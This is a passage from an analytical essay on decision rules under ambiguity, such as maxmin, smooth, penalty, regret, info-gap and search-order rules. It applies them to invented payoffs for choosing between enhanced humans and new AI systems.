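The weights *μ* represent beliefs about which prior is correct, and the shape of *φ* represents the attitude to ambiguity. If *φ* is a straight line, the rule gives the same ranking as ordinary averaging. If *φ* is concave, a loss in expected value under one prior counts against an option more than an equal gain under another counts for it.

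This calculation uses a square root for *φ* and puts equal weight on the two ends of each range. For AI, the square roots of 27 and 81 are about 5.20 and 9, which average 7.10. Squaring that average gives a certainty equivalent of 50.4, the sure payoff that the decision maker would consider just as good. For enhanced humans, the square roots of 50 and 56 average 7.28, and the certainty equivalent is 53.0. The certainty equivalent is 3.6 points below the average payoff for AI and almost equal to it for enhanced humans.

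The square root here applies to the expected value under each prior, so the spread of outcomes within a prior makes no difference. If everyone knew that AI's chance of good values was exactly 60%, AI would still score 54. Applying the square root this way is different from the mistake of taking square roots of payoffs that already allow for diminishing returns.

The smooth rule rests on three main axioms. Under the first two, the decision maker uses expected utility for lotteries with known odds and for bets on which prior is correct. The third connects these by treating any option as a bet on the priors. Under each prior, the bet pays what the option would be worth if that prior were known to be correct. Klibanoff and colleagues explain the extra caution with the example of a person who consults several experts. The person's best guess might be that one expert has a 20% chance of being the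 best informed, but the person treats that guess more carefully than a 20% chance in a lottery because it rests on much weaker information.

The result depends on both the square root and the choice to put all the weight on the two ends of each range. With equal weight on the ends, replacing the square root with another power of *x* still favors enhancement if the exponent is below about 0.86. If the square root is kept but the weight is spread evenly over each range, enhanced humans score 53.0 and AI scores 52.8, which is practically a tie.

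The results of using a square root also depend on where the payoff scale puts zero. Adding 100 to every payoff, which never changes how ordinary expected value ranks the options, would raise AI's certainty equivalent by 102.4 instead of 100. If bad AI values scored −50, AI's lowest expected value would be −8, which has no real square root. An exponential function avoids both problems. Klibanoff and colleagues show that *φ*(*x*) = −(1/*a*)*e*^(−*ax*), where *a* is a positive number, represents constant ambiguity aversion. As *a* grows without limit, the rule approaches maxmin over every prior with positive weight.

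### The penalty rule

Hansen and Sargent take another approach, in which the decision maker starts from a best guess *π*₀ but does not fully trust it. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, gives the formula and the axioms behind it. An option's score is the lowest value of

*E*(*π*) + *θR*(*π*‖*π*₀)

over all possible probability distributions *π*. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the best guess. *R* is the relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each outcome and average the results using the probabilities in *π*. The parameter *θ* sets how much the penalty counts, and a higher *θ* means more trust in the best guess.

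Suppose *θ* is 50 and the best guesses are the midpoints. For AI, the lowest score comes from cutting the chance of good values from 60% to about 20%. That reduces the expected value to 17.9 and adds a penalty of 16.9, for a total of about 35. For enhanced humans, the lowest score comes from cutting the chance from 55% to about 27%, which gives an expected value of 36.1 and a penalty of 8.1, for a total of about 44. Both reduced chances lie outside the illustrative ranges because the rule allows any distribution and does not use the set of priors.

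There is a shortcut that avoids searching for the worst distribution. The score also equals

−*θ* ln(the average of *e*^(−payoff/*θ*)),

where the average uses the best-guess probabilities. This version explains why the rule penalizes plain variance as well as ambiguity. When *θ* is large compared with the differences between payoffs, the score is close to the mean minus the variance divided by 2*θ*. The variance is 891 for enhanced humans and 1,944 for AI, so the approximation gives 44.1 and 34.6, nearly the same as the exact scores.

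If new evidence showed that AI's chance of good values was exactly 60%, that chance would no longer be ambiguous, but AI's score would stay at 35 unless the decision maker also raised *θ* or started treating the chance as a lottery with known odds. Using the same *θ* for both options also means doubting both best guesses equally. Enhanced humans therefore lead 44 to 35 because their payoffs are closer together, not because human values are more familiar.

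The axioms lead to the same conclusion. *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006) describes a broad family of rules that add a term for each prior to *E*(*π*) and take the lowest total. Maxmin belongs to this family, with a term of zero for priors inside the set and infinity for those outside it. Strzalecki shows that adding Savage's sure-thing principle, the axiom that Ellsberg's subjects broke in the three-color example, leaves only the penalty rule. That rule ranks bets that depend entirely on subjective probabilities exactly as expected utility would with a more cautious utility function. It produces Ellsberg's pattern only when someone compares such bets with lotteries whose odds are known.

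To penalize ambiguity alone, the decision maker can apply the penalty to the weights on the priors instead of to the outcomes. *Aversion to Ambiguity and Model Misspecification in Dynamic Stochastic Environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) compares two versions of the penalty. Hansen and Sargent note that the version on priors is a special case of the smooth rule, with an exponential *φ*. With equal starting weights on the two ends of each range and a penalty of 50, enhanced humans score 52.9 and AI scores 47.0. Enhanced humans still score higher, but this time because their range is narrower.

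The size of the penalty depends on the scale used to score futures, so a penalty of 50 would become 0.5 if the best future scored 1 instead of 100. Strzalecki suggests measuring *θ* with Ellsberg's urns. Suppose a bet pays 100 or 0, with a best guess of even odds but no firm evidence. Someone with a *θ* of 50 would exchange it for a known 28% chance of 100, which is a large concession. In the illustrative case, enhancement leads for any *θ* below about 535. Someone with a *θ* of 535 would need a known chance of nearly 48% to give up the same bet.

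### How much the rules agree

The table uses the same invented figures for every rule.

| Rule | Setting | Enhanced humans | New AI systems | Enhancement leads if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over priors | Equal weight on both ends | 53 | 54 | AI's average chance of good values is below 58.9% |
| Maxmin | Full ranges | 50 | 27 | AI's lowest chance is below 55.6% |
| Best and worst case | 0.6 on the worst | 52.4 | 48.6 | The weight on the worst is above 0.52 |
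| Smooth | Square root, equal weight on both ends | 53.0 | 50.4 | The exponent is below 0.86 |
| Penalty | *θ* = 50, midpoints | 44 | 35 | *θ* is below about 535 |

Four of the five rules favor enhancement, but this is weaker support than it looks, because AI leads by only one point at the midpoints and almost any caution reverses the order. If a good AI future were worth 100 instead of 90, AI would lead by seven points on average. The smooth rule would then favor AI by 56.0 to 53.0, and the best-and-worst rule would favor AI unless the worst case had more than about 63% of the weight. Maxmin would still favor enhancement by 50 to 30, and the penalty rule by 44 to 37. A decision maker should therefore recheck the payoffs before arguing about which cautious rule to use.

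### How wide to draw the set

Maxmin depends heavily on the bottom of each range, and evidence about the top makes no difference. Raising AI's lowest chance of good values from 30% to 56% would make the rule favor AI, while adding a single prior under which AI certainly has bad values would reduce AI's score to 0.

Ordinary averaging is also sensitive to the choice of priors, but it requires people to state how much weight each one should get. With maxmin, a prior that barely qualifies as reasonable can determine the result, while a slightly less reasonable one is excluded and has no effect.

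Suppose ninety-nine experts put an AI system's chance of good values at 90%, and one puts it at 30%. If all hundred are credible enough to include, AI still scores 27 under maxmin, which favors enhancement. AI scores 80.5 with equal weights and 80.3 under the smooth rule with a square root. A defender of maxmin could argue that the lone expert's figure should be left out of the set. That may be right, but the decision maker then needs a standard for excluding it, and should settle on that standard before seeing which option it helps.

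Hansen and Sargent describe one such standard, which includes every prior within a fixed relative entropy of a best guess. Lowering the chance of good values from a best guess of 60% to 30% for AI takes a relative entropy of about 0.184, but lowering it from 55% to 50% for enhanced humans takes only about 0.005. By this measure, the illustrative ranges allow more than 35 times as much doubt about AI as about enhanced humans. If the limit were 0.184 for both, the chance that enhanced humans have good values could be as low as 25%, and their lowest expected value would be about 35. Maxmin would still favor enhancement, but by 8 points instead of 23. Familiarity with human values may justify some difference in the limits, but a decision maker has to defend a difference this large.

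Another worry is that guarding against the worst case sacrifices too much performance in ordinary cases. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, estimated this loss for interest-rate policy using four models of the economy. Full protection against the worst model lowered expected performance only moderately. They also found that someone who averaged across the models would choose the same policy if they weighted one model much more heavily than the others.

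Choosing enhancement gives up one point at the midpoints and 25 points if the best case for each option is correct, but gains 23 points if the worst case for each is correct. Someone who averages could make the same choice without believing the 30% figure. If they use the midpoint for enhanced humans, they only need to put the chance of good AI values below 58.9%. So although maxmin gives AI a very pessimistic score in this example, a mildly pessimistic person could also choose enhancement.

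Weighing the worst case also does not always mean favoring inaction. If pursuing neither technology exposed people to dangers of unknown size, that option's worst case could be worse than any other's. Hansen and Sargent warn against assuming that admitting uncertainty should make policymakers passive. Some economists had inferred that concern about the worst case makes policymakers respond more aggressively to news, but Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, argues that this is not always true.

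### Whether to average the unknown odds

Many Bayesians reject all the cautious rules and would always average. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, the economist Christopher Sims describes worst-case methods as appealing shortcuts that approximate, but do not improve on, decisions based on Savage's axioms. On this view, maxmin may be useful when averaging would take too long, but should not overrule an average that someone has worked out.

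The coin toss that makes hedging attractive also gives Bayesians an argument against paying extra for Urn II. Tossing a coin to choose the color turns a bet on Urn I into an even chance, so there seems to be no reason to pay more for Urn II. But this depends on being able to bet on either color, and nobody can take the other side of the bet on AI and receive a good future if its values turn out bad. The coin toss therefore does not remove the ambiguity in choosing between enhanced humans and AI, although a Bayesian would still say that only the average matters.

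In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) also deny that Ellsberg's choices are a rational response to ambiguity. They argue that the "beliefs" in these models have little to do with what economists ordinarily mean by the word. This objection to maxmin is fair when the set *C* partly reflects how cautious someone is, but weaker when the set comes from evidence, such as a range of expert estimates. Their other main objections, about sunk costs and avoiding information, concern decisions made over time.

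The best reply to the Bayesians is that an average is only as reliable as its weights. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. A decision maker with no basis for giving the optimistic expert a weight of 50% rather than 45% can still calculate an average with either, but the two averages lead to opposite choices. Reporting a single score of 54 would hide that the choice depends on a weight nobody can justify.

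This reply supports maxmin better than it supports the smooth rule. Anyone who uses the smooth rule has already put weights on the priors, so they cannot object to averaging by saying that the weights are unavailable. They have to argue that poorly supported weights call for more caution than well-supported ones, as in the example of the experts. But someone too unsure to bet on Urn I might be equally unsure how likely each mixture of balls is, and the smooth rule treats those second-level probabilities as settled. *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* (Epstein, 2010) uses a thought experiment to challenge the rule's axioms and the claim that the rule separates ambiguity from people's attitude to it.

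The disagreement comes down to whether a person may treat two equal probabilities differently because one has better evidence behind it. Someone who thinks so can use the smooth rule if they can weight the priors, or maxmin if they can say only which priors are reasonable. Anyone who disagrees should average over the priors and state how much the weights could change before the choice would change.

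### A worst case on one side only

The most common mistake with these rules is to compare the worst case for AI with a single best guess for enhanced humans. The mistake is easy to make because the dangers of AI are vivid and human values seem known. In the illustrative figures, it raises the value for enhanced humans from 50 to 53 and leaves the value for AI at 27, so the choice stays the same. But when the range for enhanced humans is wide, the mistake can reverse the choice.

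Suppose the enhanced humans are heavily upgraded emulations with a 20% to 90% chance of having good values, and the AI, which comes from a well-tested design, has a 40% to 80% chance. These ranges are also invented, and the payoffs are the same as before.

| Comparison | Emulations | New AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess for both | 53 | 54 |
| Worst case for both | 32 | 36 |
| Best guess for emulations, worst case for AI | 53 | 36 |

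AI leads in both consistent comparisons, but emulations lead by 17 points in the inconsistent one. The mistake can also favor AI. With the original figures, enhanced humans score 50 in the worst case and AI scores 54 on the best guess, so comparing those two numbers puts AI ahead, although enhancement is far ahead under maxmin.

The mistake is to consider the whole set *C* of priors for one option and only one prior for the other. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, each option's score is its lowest expected value over *C*. The two options may reach their lowest values under different priors in that set.

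There are three ways to check an argument for this mistake.

1. Compare an option with itself. A sound method gives a tie, but the mixed method scores the emulations at 53 on one side and 32 on the other.
2. Swap the treatments, using the worst case for enhanced humans and the best guess for AI. If the choice changes, recalculate with the same treatment for both before drawing any conclusion.
3. Write each prior as a pair of chances, one for enhanced humans and one for AI. If the first number is the same in every pair, ask what evidence rules out the alternatives.

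The third check also finds arguments that include a range for humans but never use it. Any good reasons to give enhanced humans a narrow range should determine the ends of that range, and the rule should then treat both ranges the same way.

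## Rules that compare the options with each other

Maxmin scores each option by its lowest expected value and ignores what the other option would have yielded under the same prior. This can lead to oddly cautious choices. If one option yields 1 whatever happens and another yields either 0 or 100, maxmin chooses the first, although it can do at most 1 point better than the second and could do 99 worse. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recount that Savage objected to this pessimism in a 1951 review of a book by the statistician Abraham Wald. Savage suggested looking at how far each option falls short of the best one.

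### Minimax regret

Regret is the shortfall between what an option yields and what the best available option would have yielded. If *w*(*c*, *s*) is the value of option *c* when state *s* is true, the regret from choosing *c* is

max *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*), taking the maximum over every available option *d*.

Minimax regret selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the example above, the sure 1 could cause a regret of up to 99 and the gamble a regret of at most 1, so the rule selects the gamble.

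Which option looks better when they are compared by regret depends on what counts as a state. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski 2019) follows a tradition in which each state is a probability distribution, so regret is the difference between two expected values. A state can also be a final outcome, such as "enhanced humans turn out good and AI turns out bad". With the invented figures used earlier, the two definitions give opposite answers.

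| Regret measured between | Worst regret from choosing enhancement | Worst regret from choosing AI | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected values, across priors | 81 − 50 = 31 | 56 − 27 = 29 | AI |
| Final outcomes | 90 − 20 = 70 | 80 − 0 = 80 | Enhancement |

The result for expected values is less cautious than it looks. With two options and a set of priors that contains every pair of chances, AI has the smaller worst regret because 56 − 27 is less than 81 − 50. Rearranging gives 56 + 50 < 81 + 27, which means only that AI has the higher midpoint. AI's two-point advantage in regret is twice its one-point lead at the midpoint. Averaging the two ends with equal weight and minimizing this kind of regret will therefore always favor the same one of two options, so their agreement counts as only one piece of support.

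Regret between final outcomes ignores probabilities, so enhancement would still win by 70 to 80 even if everyone agreed that AI had a 99% chance of good values. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) helps explain this by describing an existing rule, minimax expected regret, which averages an option's regret across the outcomes under each prior and takes the highest average. If the set of priors contains every possible probability distribution, this rule ranks options exactly as regret between final outcomes does. Regret between final outcomes therefore suits a person whose evidence rules out no probabilities, or an official whom others will judge by what happened rather than by what anyone could have known. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) similarly interprets worst-case regret as the most compensation a policymaker might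 have to pay.

Regret between expected values suits someone who accepts bad luck but wants to avoid having misjudged the odds. Minimax expected regret lies between these two versions. On the invented figures, it is 36 for enhancement and 39.2 for AI if the two kinds of mind turn out good or bad independently, which favors enhancement. If they turn out good or bad together as often as their probabilities allow, it is 33 for enhancement and 32 for AI, which favors AI. Anyone who uses this measure therefore has to estimate how strongly the two outcomes are correlated, which isn't necessary when comparing expected values alone.

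### How the menu changes the answer

Regret depends on which other options are available. Halpern and Leung illustrate this with a delivery robot that has dropped a box of cupcakes and doesn't know whether one or ten are broken. In those two cases, the payoffs are 10,000 and −10,000 if it carries on, 5,001 and −4,999 if it checks the box first, and 0 either way if it goes back. Checking has the smallest worst regret, 4,999. Adding a fourth option with payoffs of 20,000 and −20,000 raises the worst regret from checking to 14,999, while the worst regret from carrying on stays at 10,000. A robot that minimizes its worst regret should now carry on, even though it wouldn't choose the new option and the payoffs of the old ones haven't changed.

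The same can happen with enhanced humans and AI. Suppose engineers propose a second AI design with the opposite strengths. Its expected value is 60 when the first design has a 30% chance of good values, and falls steadily to 45 as that chance rises to 90% (these figures are invented too). If regret is calculated as the difference between expected values, adding the second design leaves the worst regret for enhancement at 31 but raises it from 29 to 33 for the first AI design. The second design has a worst regret of 36, so it ranks last, but adding it changes the rule's choice from the first AI design to enhancement.

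People can manipulate the minimax-regret rule by adding options. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a new option with the right costs. It also shows that every rule based on regrets has this weakness unless it amounts to minimizing expected cost. Maxmin does not have this weakness because an option's score doesn't depend on the other options.

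Defenders can reply that only some additions matter. Adding an option that isn't strictly the best in any state doesn't change the regret of any other option, so nobody can sway the result by adding useless proposals. Someone could still sway it by leaving out or inventing a serious rival. A decision maker who uses regret should therefore fix the menu first, include waiting and any feasible compromise, and remove options that nobody could carry out.

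Another complaint is that the rule gives a barely credible prior as much weight as a well-supported one. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) multiplies the regret in each state by a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how fully the decision maker accepts that state as possible. These weights need not add up to 1, so lowering one does not raise the others. Suppose a government considers only the ends of the ranges and gives a weight of 0.9 to priors in which AI's chance is 90%. The worst regret from enhancement falls from 31 to 27.9, which is below AI's 29, so the government switches from AI to enhancement. The same weighting can fail badly with maxmin. If all payoffs are positive, a state with a weight of 0 gets a score of 0, so a state that the decision maker regards as impossible becomes the worst case.

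### Good enough under the largest error

Another approach is to set a minimum and ask which option is more certain to reach it. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, built info-gap theory on this idea. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, the central question is how wrong the data and models could be before a decision stopped giving an adequate result.

For each option, start from the best estimate of the chance that its values are good. Let *r* be the lowest acceptable expected value. The option's robustness is the largest error in the estimate that still leaves the expected value at *r* or above, even if the error is in the unfavorable direction. With the invented midpoints of 55% and 60%, the robustness is

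- (53 − *r*)/60 for enhanced humans, and
- (54 − *r*)/90 for AI.

AI starts one point higher, but each percentage point of error costs it 0.9 points and costs enhanced humans only 0.6.

| Lowest acceptable expected value | Error that enhanced humans can tolerate | Error that AI can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38 percentage points | 27 |
| 40 | 22 | 16 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 51 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 52 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
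| 54 | Cannot reach it | 0 |

Enhanced humans are more robust for any requirement below 51, and AI is more robust for requirements from 51 to 54. In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim (2016) discusses such crossings in monetary policy. In *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, Ben-Haim (2001) pairs robustness with an "opportunity function", which concerns how easily an option could bring a windfall. For an option to reach an expected value of 70, its chance of good values would have to be higher than estimated, by about 18 percentage points for AI and about 28 for enhanced humans. So a person who wants a safe minimum and a person who hopes for a windfall can reasonably prefer different options from the same estimates.

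Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend robust satisficing as a standard of rationality when trying to maximize may be self-deceptive. Robust satisficing means choosing the option that gives a good enough result under the widest set of circumstances.

Critics' two main objections to info-gap theory both appear in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*. The first is that it is a maximin rule in disguise. This description is fair, since the calculation finds the worst case within each size of error, but a maximin rule may still be useful. The second objection, that the method is local, is more serious. The method measures errors outward from a best estimate, which under deep uncertainty may be far from the truth.

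The table also treats an error of ten percentage points as equally plausible for both kinds of mind, although the illustrative range extends 30 points either side of the midpoint for AI and only 5 for enhanced humans. If we measure each option's error as a share of that 30 or 5, the crossing moves from 51 to about 52.9, and enhanced humans are more robust for nearly every requirement that either option can meet. The choice of unit for errors therefore needs as much justification as the choice of requirement.

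It also matters whether the requirement applies to the expected value or the final outcome. AI can have an expected value of 54 and still have a 40% chance of leading to a future worth 0. A decision maker who wants to avoid catastrophe should therefore set a minimum for the final outcome. On these figures, enhanced humans always reach a minimum of 20, while AI reaches it only if its values are good, which has a 30% to 90% chance. If the minimum were 85, only AI could reach it.

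### Priors as voters

In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine whether robust satisficing makes sense as a norm, not just as a useful technique. They start from Robust Decision Making, a RAND Corporation method in which analysts simulate many possible futures and look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them. In one application, analysts compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions.

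Mogensen and Thorstad object that a policy that is best on one estimate may be disastrous on others that the evidence allows. They think maxmin and the rule that weighs the best and worst cases don't solve this, because both rules ignore all but the most extreme priors. They prefer to treat the set of priors as a committee in which every member votes.

If members vote only for their favorite option, the result can depend on how the options are listed. Suppose each prior votes this way and every pair of chances in the illustrative ranges counts equally. AI then wins with 52% of the vote. But if engineers divide AI into two similar designs, and each is the favorite of half of AI's supporters, the designs get 26% each and enhancement wins with 48%. People can subdivide almost any policy like this.

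Approval voting avoids the problem because each prior votes for every option whose expected value meets a fixed minimum, so similar designs don't take votes from each other. With a minimum of 50, all the priors approve of enhancement and 57% approve of AI. With a minimum of 55, 17% approve of enhancement and 48% of AI. The winner changes at about 52.9, as it does when errors are measured against the width of each range.

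Robust Decision Making usually defines "good enough" as having little regret, so whether an option passes again depends on the other options available. Mogensen and Thorstad also object that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it and the regret was therefore zero. For dangers this large, they want "good enough" to mean meeting a fixed minimum.

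They acknowledge the difficulties. To say that "most" priors approve of an option, we need a way to measure the size of a group of priors, and that measure looks much like a probability distribution over them. If it is one, we can average the priors into a single probability, and the method becomes the one its users wanted to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that no member of the set may be the correct one, and that the whole set is the right response to limited evidence. The measure would then not be a probability of anything. But people who use the method often say that the probabilities are "unknown", which implies that one of them is correct. The reply also doesn't work for anyone who counts possible futures instead of priors, because exactly one future will happen.

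A track record can't settle the matter either, because nobody has yet seen the long-run results of decisions made this way. Approval voting's advantage over voting for a single favorite does not prove that it beats every other voting method, many of which need no minimum. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude only that the norm deserves more study. Their argument for a fixed minimum seems stronger than their argument for counting priors, and a decision maker can accept the first without the second.

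### When neither option wins everywhere

All of these rules produce a winner, but some theorists think the evidence may not support one. The economist Truman Bewley built a theory of choice on unanimity, which requires an option to do better than the other under every prior. Neither enhanced humans nor AI meets that requirement on the illustrative ranges.

This deadlock differs from a tie. If two options were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would settle the choice. Here, raising the payoff of a good AI from 90 to 91 doesn't settle it, since AI would still do worse than enhancement under the pessimistic priors. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield) points out that people are often in this position in ordinary life, and argues that decision theorists should give them advice instead of calling them irrational.

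In *On indeterminate probabilities*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1974) proposes a more permissive rule, under which an option is admissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one prior in the set. Enhancement and AI are both admissible, so a decision maker may choose either.

Unanimity and admissibility give different results once a compromise is available. Suppose people could divide the future equally between enhanced humans and AI, losing 1 point to friction. Under the priors that favor AI most, the shared future would be worth 64.5, compared with 81 for AI and 50 for enhancement. Under those that favor enhancement most, it would be worth 40.5, compared with 27 for AI and 56 for enhancement. Unanimity does not rule out the shared future, because neither pure option beats it under every prior, but Levi's admissibility rule does, because it is not the best option under any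 prior. Minimax regret between expected values would select it, because its worst regret is only 16.5.

Levi's supporters can ask why anyone should pick an option that isn't best on any reasonable estimate. The answer is that the decision maker does not have a single estimate, and the shared future is never far from the best. Levi's side may be more persuasive to people who think that one prior in the set must be correct. If the set itself is the right state of belief, there is little reason to require that a choice be best under at least one prior in it.

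### Breaking the deadlock

Bewley's solution is to keep the status quo unless every prior favors a change. Without such a rule, a government that treats both options as permissible could start an AI program, switch to enhancement, and then switch to a slightly worse AI program whose good outcome is worth 89. Each step looks permissible, but the government ends up with something worse than it started with under every prior. Bewley's rule prevents this because the government switches only when the new option is better under every prior.

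The status quo is hard to define. It could mean that today's humans stay in charge, or that AI companies carry on as they are, which leads to AI first if nobody coordinates. Choosing either one as the default settles the argument without any evidence.

Other rules treat the status quo as one more option. Suppose that leaving today's humans in charge had a known value of 45 (also an invented figure), and the only alternative was AI. Maximin would keep the status quo, because 45 is more than AI's worst case of 27. Minimax regret would choose AI, because the status quo could turn out 36 points worse than AI, while AI could turn out at most 18 points worse than the status quo. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes the same split for a planner who knows the value of the current policy but only bounds on the value of its rival. Maximin keeps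 the current policy whatever the evidence, and minimax regret chooses the rival if the midpoint of its bounds is higher than the current policy's value.

A mixture can help if the two kinds of mind can share the future. Ignoring friction, giving AI about 52% of it would reduce the worst regret between expected values to 15. Dominitz and Manski (2026) note that a health planner can give different treatments to different fractions of a population, but a clinician with a single patient has to choose one. Humanity resembles the single patient if whichever kind of mind becomes more powerful can take everything.

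A second criterion can also decide between the admissible options. Levi allowed the decision maker to compare how bad each of them could be. Enhancement would then be chosen, since its worst payoff is 20 and AI's is 0. Someone else might compare the best payoffs and choose AI, so the second criterion needs its own defense. People who adopt one only after discovering the deadlock may be tempted to pick whichever criterion gives the answer they wanted.

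### Choosing a rule

Dominitz and Manski, in their paper on superintelligence, observe that when no option is at least as good as the others in every state, no rule for choosing among them is best. At most, some rules are reasonable, and a decision maker can still choose among those rules in an orderly way.

1. State the purpose. Regret suits someone who wants to stay close to the best available result, a fixed minimum suits someone who mainly wants to avoid disaster, and unanimity suits someone who will act only on grounds that every reasonable person would accept.
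2. Fix the menu, the payoffs and the set of priors before calculating anything.
3. Run several rules on the same figures, including an ordinary average and maxmin.
4. Report each verdict together with the judgment it turns on and the change that would alter it.

For the rules introduced here, the fourth step gives the following entries on the invented figures.

| Rule | Verdict | Judgment it turns on | A change that would alter it |
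|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, expected values | AI | Where the ends of each range lie | The top of AI's range falls from 90% to below 87.8% |
| Minimax regret, final outcomes | Enhancement | How bad the bad futures are | A bad human future scores below 10 instead of 20 |
| Robust satisficing from the midpoints | Enhancement | What counts as good enough | The required expected value rises above 51 |
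| Unanimity | No verdict | Which priors are reasonable | AI's whole range lies below 55.6% or above 62.2% |

Some of these changes could happen more easily than others. A few new test results could move the top of AI's range by two or three percentage points, so the first row's result in favor of AI could easily change. Evidence alone cannot set the required expected value, because that depends on how much the decision maker would give up for safety. On these figures, a government that would accept an expected value of 40, and cares most about reaching it, has a fairly stable reason to choose enhancement. A government that considers anything below 52 a failure should choose AI if it trusts the midpoints and thinks both estimates are equally likely to be wrong.

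## Deciding which comes first when a step cannot be undone

The rules so far treat the decision as a single choice between enhanced humans and new AI systems, but a government that tries one first may be able to try the other later. The best order then depends on what each option offers and whether people could recover if it went badly.

### When people can discard a bad result

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman found the best order in which to try options when recovery is easy. He describes a person facing several closed boxes, each of which contains an unknown reward and costs something to open. After opening a box, the person can stop and keep the best reward found so far, or pay to open another.

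Weitzman gives an example in which it is a mistake to start with the box that has the highest expected value. A company can develop two technologies for making the same product and will use only one of them. The alpha technology costs 15, takes one period, and would save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The omega technology costs 20, takes two periods, and would save 240 with a probability of 20% and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10% per period, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing only omega is worth 19.7. But a search that starts with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for one that starts with alpha. Starting with omega is better because the company can still turn to alpha if omega fails, and doesn't have to pay for alpha if omega succeeds.

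Weitzman's rule gives each box a reservation value, which is the sure reward that would leave the person indifferent between keeping it and opening the box. If there are no delays, the reservation value *z* is the number for which

cost of opening = average of max(reward − *z*, 0).

The person opens the box with the highest *z* first, and stops once the best reward so far is greater than the *z* of every unopened box.

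In the invented example, enhanced humans yield 80 if their values are good and 20 if not, while AI yields 90 or 0. The midpoint chance of good values is 55% for enhanced humans and 60% for AI. Suppose trying either one lowers the payoff by 3. For AI, 3 = 0.6 × (90 − *z*), so *z* is 85. For enhanced humans, 3 = 0.55 × (80 − *z*), so *z* is about 74.5. AI therefore comes first under the rule.

Trying AI first is worth 71 after costs, and trying enhancement first is worth 69.2. The final result is equally good on average in both orders, but trying AI first has lower costs on average. Someone who starts with enhanced humans will go on to try AI whatever happens, because 80 and 20 are both below 85. Someone who starts with AI has a 60% chance of being able to stop there. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work on Weitzman's problem, gives the same explanation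 for a similar example, which is that the better box to open first is the one whose contents affect what to do next.

Rewards below *z* do not affect the reservation value. If a bad AI were worth −100 instead of 0, the AI option's reservation value would still be 85, as long as people could discard a bad AI. AI's wide spread of possible outcomes, which counts against it under cautious rules, is an advantage here. Weitzman recommends investigating unlikely but very valuable possibilities early.

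### When a bad AI is permanent

People may not be able to discard a powerful AI with bad values. Weitzman allows for this in a footnote, where opening a box may cause a catastrophic accident that destroys every reward and ends the search. If a bad AI is an accident of this kind, its reservation value has to satisfy

3 = 0.6 × (90 − *z*) − 0.4 × *z*.

The last term is the 40% chance of losing the reward the person already holds. Now *z* is 51, well below the 74.5 for enhanced humans, so the order reverses. The decision maker should try enhancement first, stop if it goes well, and build AI only if it goes badly.

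The table gives the value of each order after costs, using the same invented figures. A permanent bad result ends the search.

| Bad results that people can undo | AI first | Enhancement first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 71 | 69 |
| Enhanced humans only | 51 | 64 |
| AI only | 71 | 52 |
| Neither | 51 | 50 |

Irreversibility favors trying enhancement first only if a bad AI is harder to undo than enhanced humans who turn out badly. If neither can be undone, there is no second attempt, and AI has the same one-point lead as before. But enhancement first can do better even if the difference in reversibility is only partial. If a bad AI is always permanent, enhancement first does better as long as people have more than about a 7% chance of replacing enhanced humans who turn out badly. If people can always replace them, AI first does better only if the chance of undoing a bad AI is above about 79%.

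The argument from irreversibility supports some kinds of enhancement more than others. Genetically edited children who grow up among billions of other people would probably be much easier to restrain than an AI more capable than everyone, but a small group of upgraded brain emulations that controlled the world's computers might not be.

In a variant of the problem, someone intends to take both steps eventually and must choose the order. Consider a mining machine that can dig several mines in turn but may break down for good after each one. Weitzman shows that the owner should start with the mine that has the most gold per unit of breakdown risk. In an invented example, one mine holds 10 units of gold and has a 5% chance of breaking the machine, while another holds 50 units and has a 40% chance. The smaller mine has the higher ratio, 200 against 125, and digging it first yields 57.5 units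 on average, compared with 56 in the other order. A smaller, safer step can therefore be the better one to take first even when the riskier step offers five times as much.

Weitzman warns that his rule depends heavily on its assumptions. It requires the contents of the boxes to be independent, but people might learn about one kind of mind from the other. In that case, Weitzman thinks it would be better, other things equal, to start with the box that reveals most about the rest. The rule also requires a person to open a box before taking what is inside. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops that requirement and finds that this can change both the order in which to open boxes and when to stop. Doval's model fits a government that would hand power to an AI without examining it.

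### What it is worth to keep the choice open

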